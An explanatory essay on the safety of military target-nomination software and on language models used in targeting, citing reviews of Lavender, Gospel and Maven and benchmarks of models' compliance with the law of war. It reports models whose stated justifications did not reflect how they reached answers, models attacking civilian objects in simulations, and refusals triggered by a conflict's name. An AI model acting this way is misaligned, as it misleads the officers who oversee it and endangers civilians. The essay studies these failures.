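Target-nomination software combines information from many sources and lists what a force might attack. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the software turns intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a legal adviser weigh the result.

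Requiring people to approve every strike is a strong protection at a small scale, but it can weaken when more nominations leave reviewers less time for each one. Suppose 1% of the software's nominations are wrong and reviewers have 333 hours in total. With 1,000 nominations, they have 20 minutes for each and might catch eight of the ten errors. With 10,000, they have two minutes for each and might catch only 30 of the 100. Ten times as many nominations would then leave 35 times as many undetected errors, 70 instead of two. These detection rates are invented, but reviewers would probably do worse in two minutes than in 20.

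It also matters what the 1% refers to, because rare targets cause the same problem here as in air defence. If one person in 100 is a fighter, software that labels 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly produces a target list that is half civilians.

Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best-known target-nomination systems. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite press reports that Israeli forces used such software with extensive oversight before October 2023 and relaxed the review afterwards. One person quoted in the reports said of the targets, "We didn't go through them one by one". If the reports are right, this change of policy was enough to increase the danger, whether or not the code changed.

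Outsiders do not know how accurate the two systems are. Mishra and colleagues write that the systems enable high-precision targeting, while the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, blames them for facilitating massacres of civilians. The institute points out that nobody has published an evaluation of either system, which leaves the claim of high precision unsupported and makes it hard to separate the software's errors from its users' decisions. It argues for a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide evidence that it is safe for specific uses.

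### Scope, data and human use

Probasco and colleagues propose that, before relying on such software, commanders ask about its scope, its data, and how people will use it.

Scope means the tasks and conditions for which developers have tested the software. A program that calculates which ground a sniper can see has a narrow scope, and an engineer can check it against a map. A chatbot that identifies enemy units, summarises intelligence, proposes attacks and sends orders to drones has almost no limits on its scope, and its friendly conversation encourages people to use it for tasks that nobody tested. Predictions need extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physics, as the predicted impact point of a ballistic missile does. Some uncertainty will remain however much data the software has.

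A system can face conditions outside its scope even when its task stays the same. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for analysing imagery. Its developers had trained it largely on data from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until they added satellite images from there.

The system's data may not support its conclusions. A single unit with good communications can send so many reports that its area appears more important than it is. Enemies hide their most valuable weapons, so the system has few examples of them to learn from. Simulation can fill gaps in the data on missiles and ships, because engineers understand their physics, but it works much less well for human behaviour.

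The wording of an output can affect how people interpret it. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives a 90% chance of an uprising with one that shows how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past. The second version prompts the officer to ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble this one. Speed can also mislead an organisation if headquarters concludes that faster software needs fewer staff.

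### The four strategies for nomination software

A narrow scope is the closest these systems come to inherently safe design. Software that lists only radar sites cannot put a civilian's name on a strike list, although it can still give the wrong coordinates for a radar site. Keeping the software unconnected to any weapon also prevents it from firing one itself.

Capping how many targets the software sends for human review can create a safety reserve. If the reviewers can properly check 180 targets a day and the software may send them no more than 90, the review has a safety factor of 2. The cap protects the reviewers' time from the demand for more targets, which is also what makes the software attractive. It would meet resistance, because a commander with 10,000 nominations would have to leave most of them unused.

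Planned strikes are comparatively easy to make fail-safe. If the data are old or the sources conflict, the target stays off the strike list until people have verified it from other evidence. Nominations should also expire. It is harder to guard against software that keeps producing a plausible list from a broken data feed, because nobody notices the failure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that staff who defer to software for years may lose the skill to assess targets themselves, so manual work would no longer be a dependable fallback.

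Probasco and colleagues recommend only procedural measures. Commanders should set conditions for using the software and withdraw it when conditions change. Operators should pass an examination, and whole units should keep proving that they can use the software properly. Each unit should also have an AI safety officer, who would record incidents and share them with developers. The recommendations assume that humans are the last line of defence, which may be true. But none of them limits how many nominations the humans receive, so even a well-trained unit can run out of time to review them.

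A system approved for one use can also be put to another. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep" and argue that a new function needs a new legal review. They add that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a conventional weapons review, because the problem is the speed and volume of their use. A review that covered volume would have to set a limit on how much the system is used.

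### Whether a human decision is enough

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, even though such software now shapes decisions to kill. They want an updated directive to require one named, accountable person for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage, and legal reviews of the software.

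Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a human still decides. Commanders have always relied on maps, informants and staff estimates, any of which may be wrong, and nobody treats a map as a weapon. The law holds the commander responsible whatever tools the staff used, a point on which Assaad and Dorsey agree. A rule that covered all analytical software might also require a senior panel to review weather forecasts.

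The reply is correct about responsibility but does not answer the safety objection. A commander who chooses among five targets has made a decision, but cannot choose a sixth option that the software left out or notice that all five came from one mistaken intercept. Automation bias makes this worse. Unlike a map, the software can also produce 10,000 proposals for attack. A sensible rule would apply the directive to any software whose output names something to strike. That would cover Lavender, had it been American, but not weather forecasts.

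Rosen and Anderson-Samways want language models in these systems to leave readable records of their reasoning, which may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Probasco and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave justifications that did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Auditors should keep the records, but an officer should not treat a fluent explanation as independent evidence that the model is right.

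### Language models and the law of war

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have already been used in this work. ARI cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, as part of Maven, in the 2026 war with Iran. Those operations included documented targeting errors, but the reports do not establish whether Claude contributed to any of them.

Published tests are discouraging, though newer models show some improvement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three now-old models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models accepted more civilian casualties as the crises went on. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how models adapted for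 military use would behave.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and measured how often the models' recommendations complied with the law.

| Models | Recommendations that complied |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0–92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |
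| The same small models, heavily compressed | 7.5–14.5% |

The scenarios deliberately contained legal dilemmas, so the failure rates would probably be lower on routine targets. Most violations came from failing to notice a legal limit, such as a hospital's protected status. A separate list of protected sites could partly correct this. The last row matters for running a model on a drone or a soldier's computer, where compression saves memory and time.

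The three language models that graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among the nine models tested. They ranked first and second among the commercial models and first among the large open ones. They may simply be better, but human graders would have ruled out the possibility that the models scored their own answers too highly.

Refusals were a poor safeguard. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and still complied less often than Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 8.1%. Li and colleagues judged the violence in the two regions to be comparable, but the commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any set in the post-Soviet region. The refusals seem to have been triggered by the name of the conflict rather than by doubt about the target, which a useful reject option would respond to.

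*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models with 519 questions drawn from US doctrine on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and also found large differences between the models. None of these tests included real sensor data or human reviewers, so they measure a model's grasp of the rules and cannot show how often a nomination system would make errors.

### What the developers still forbid

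Mishra and colleagues report that Google, Meta and OpenAI have lifted their bans on military use of their models. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in March 2026 it sued the Trump administration over a dispute with the Pentagon.

Even if Anthropic won, its limit on autonomous weapons would not cover most target nomination, because a person formally approves each strike. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap. A developer could instead restrict target nomination directly, for example by requiring a minimum review time per target, but it would have few ways to check compliance on a classified network.

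The table sets out what each strategy becomes in the two applications.

| | Attack drone without a link | Target-nomination software |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | A person marks the target before the link fails; otherwise narrow limits on area, time and target type | A narrow list of target types; no connection to weapons |
| Safety reserve | A short limit on how long the drone may lose sight of its target | Fewer nominations than reviewers can properly check |
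| Safe fail | Breaks off when it loses the track or reaches a limit | Withholds or expires doubtful nominations; staff work by hand |
| Procedural safeguards | Approval and checks before launch; tests under jamming | Qualified operators, independent evidence for each target, incident records |
| Safe state | Attack abandoned, warhead inert, drone down away from people | Target off the strike list until people have verified it |
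| Main residual risk | The drone attacks the wrong object and nobody can stop it | People approve wrong targets because they lack the time or evidence to reject them |
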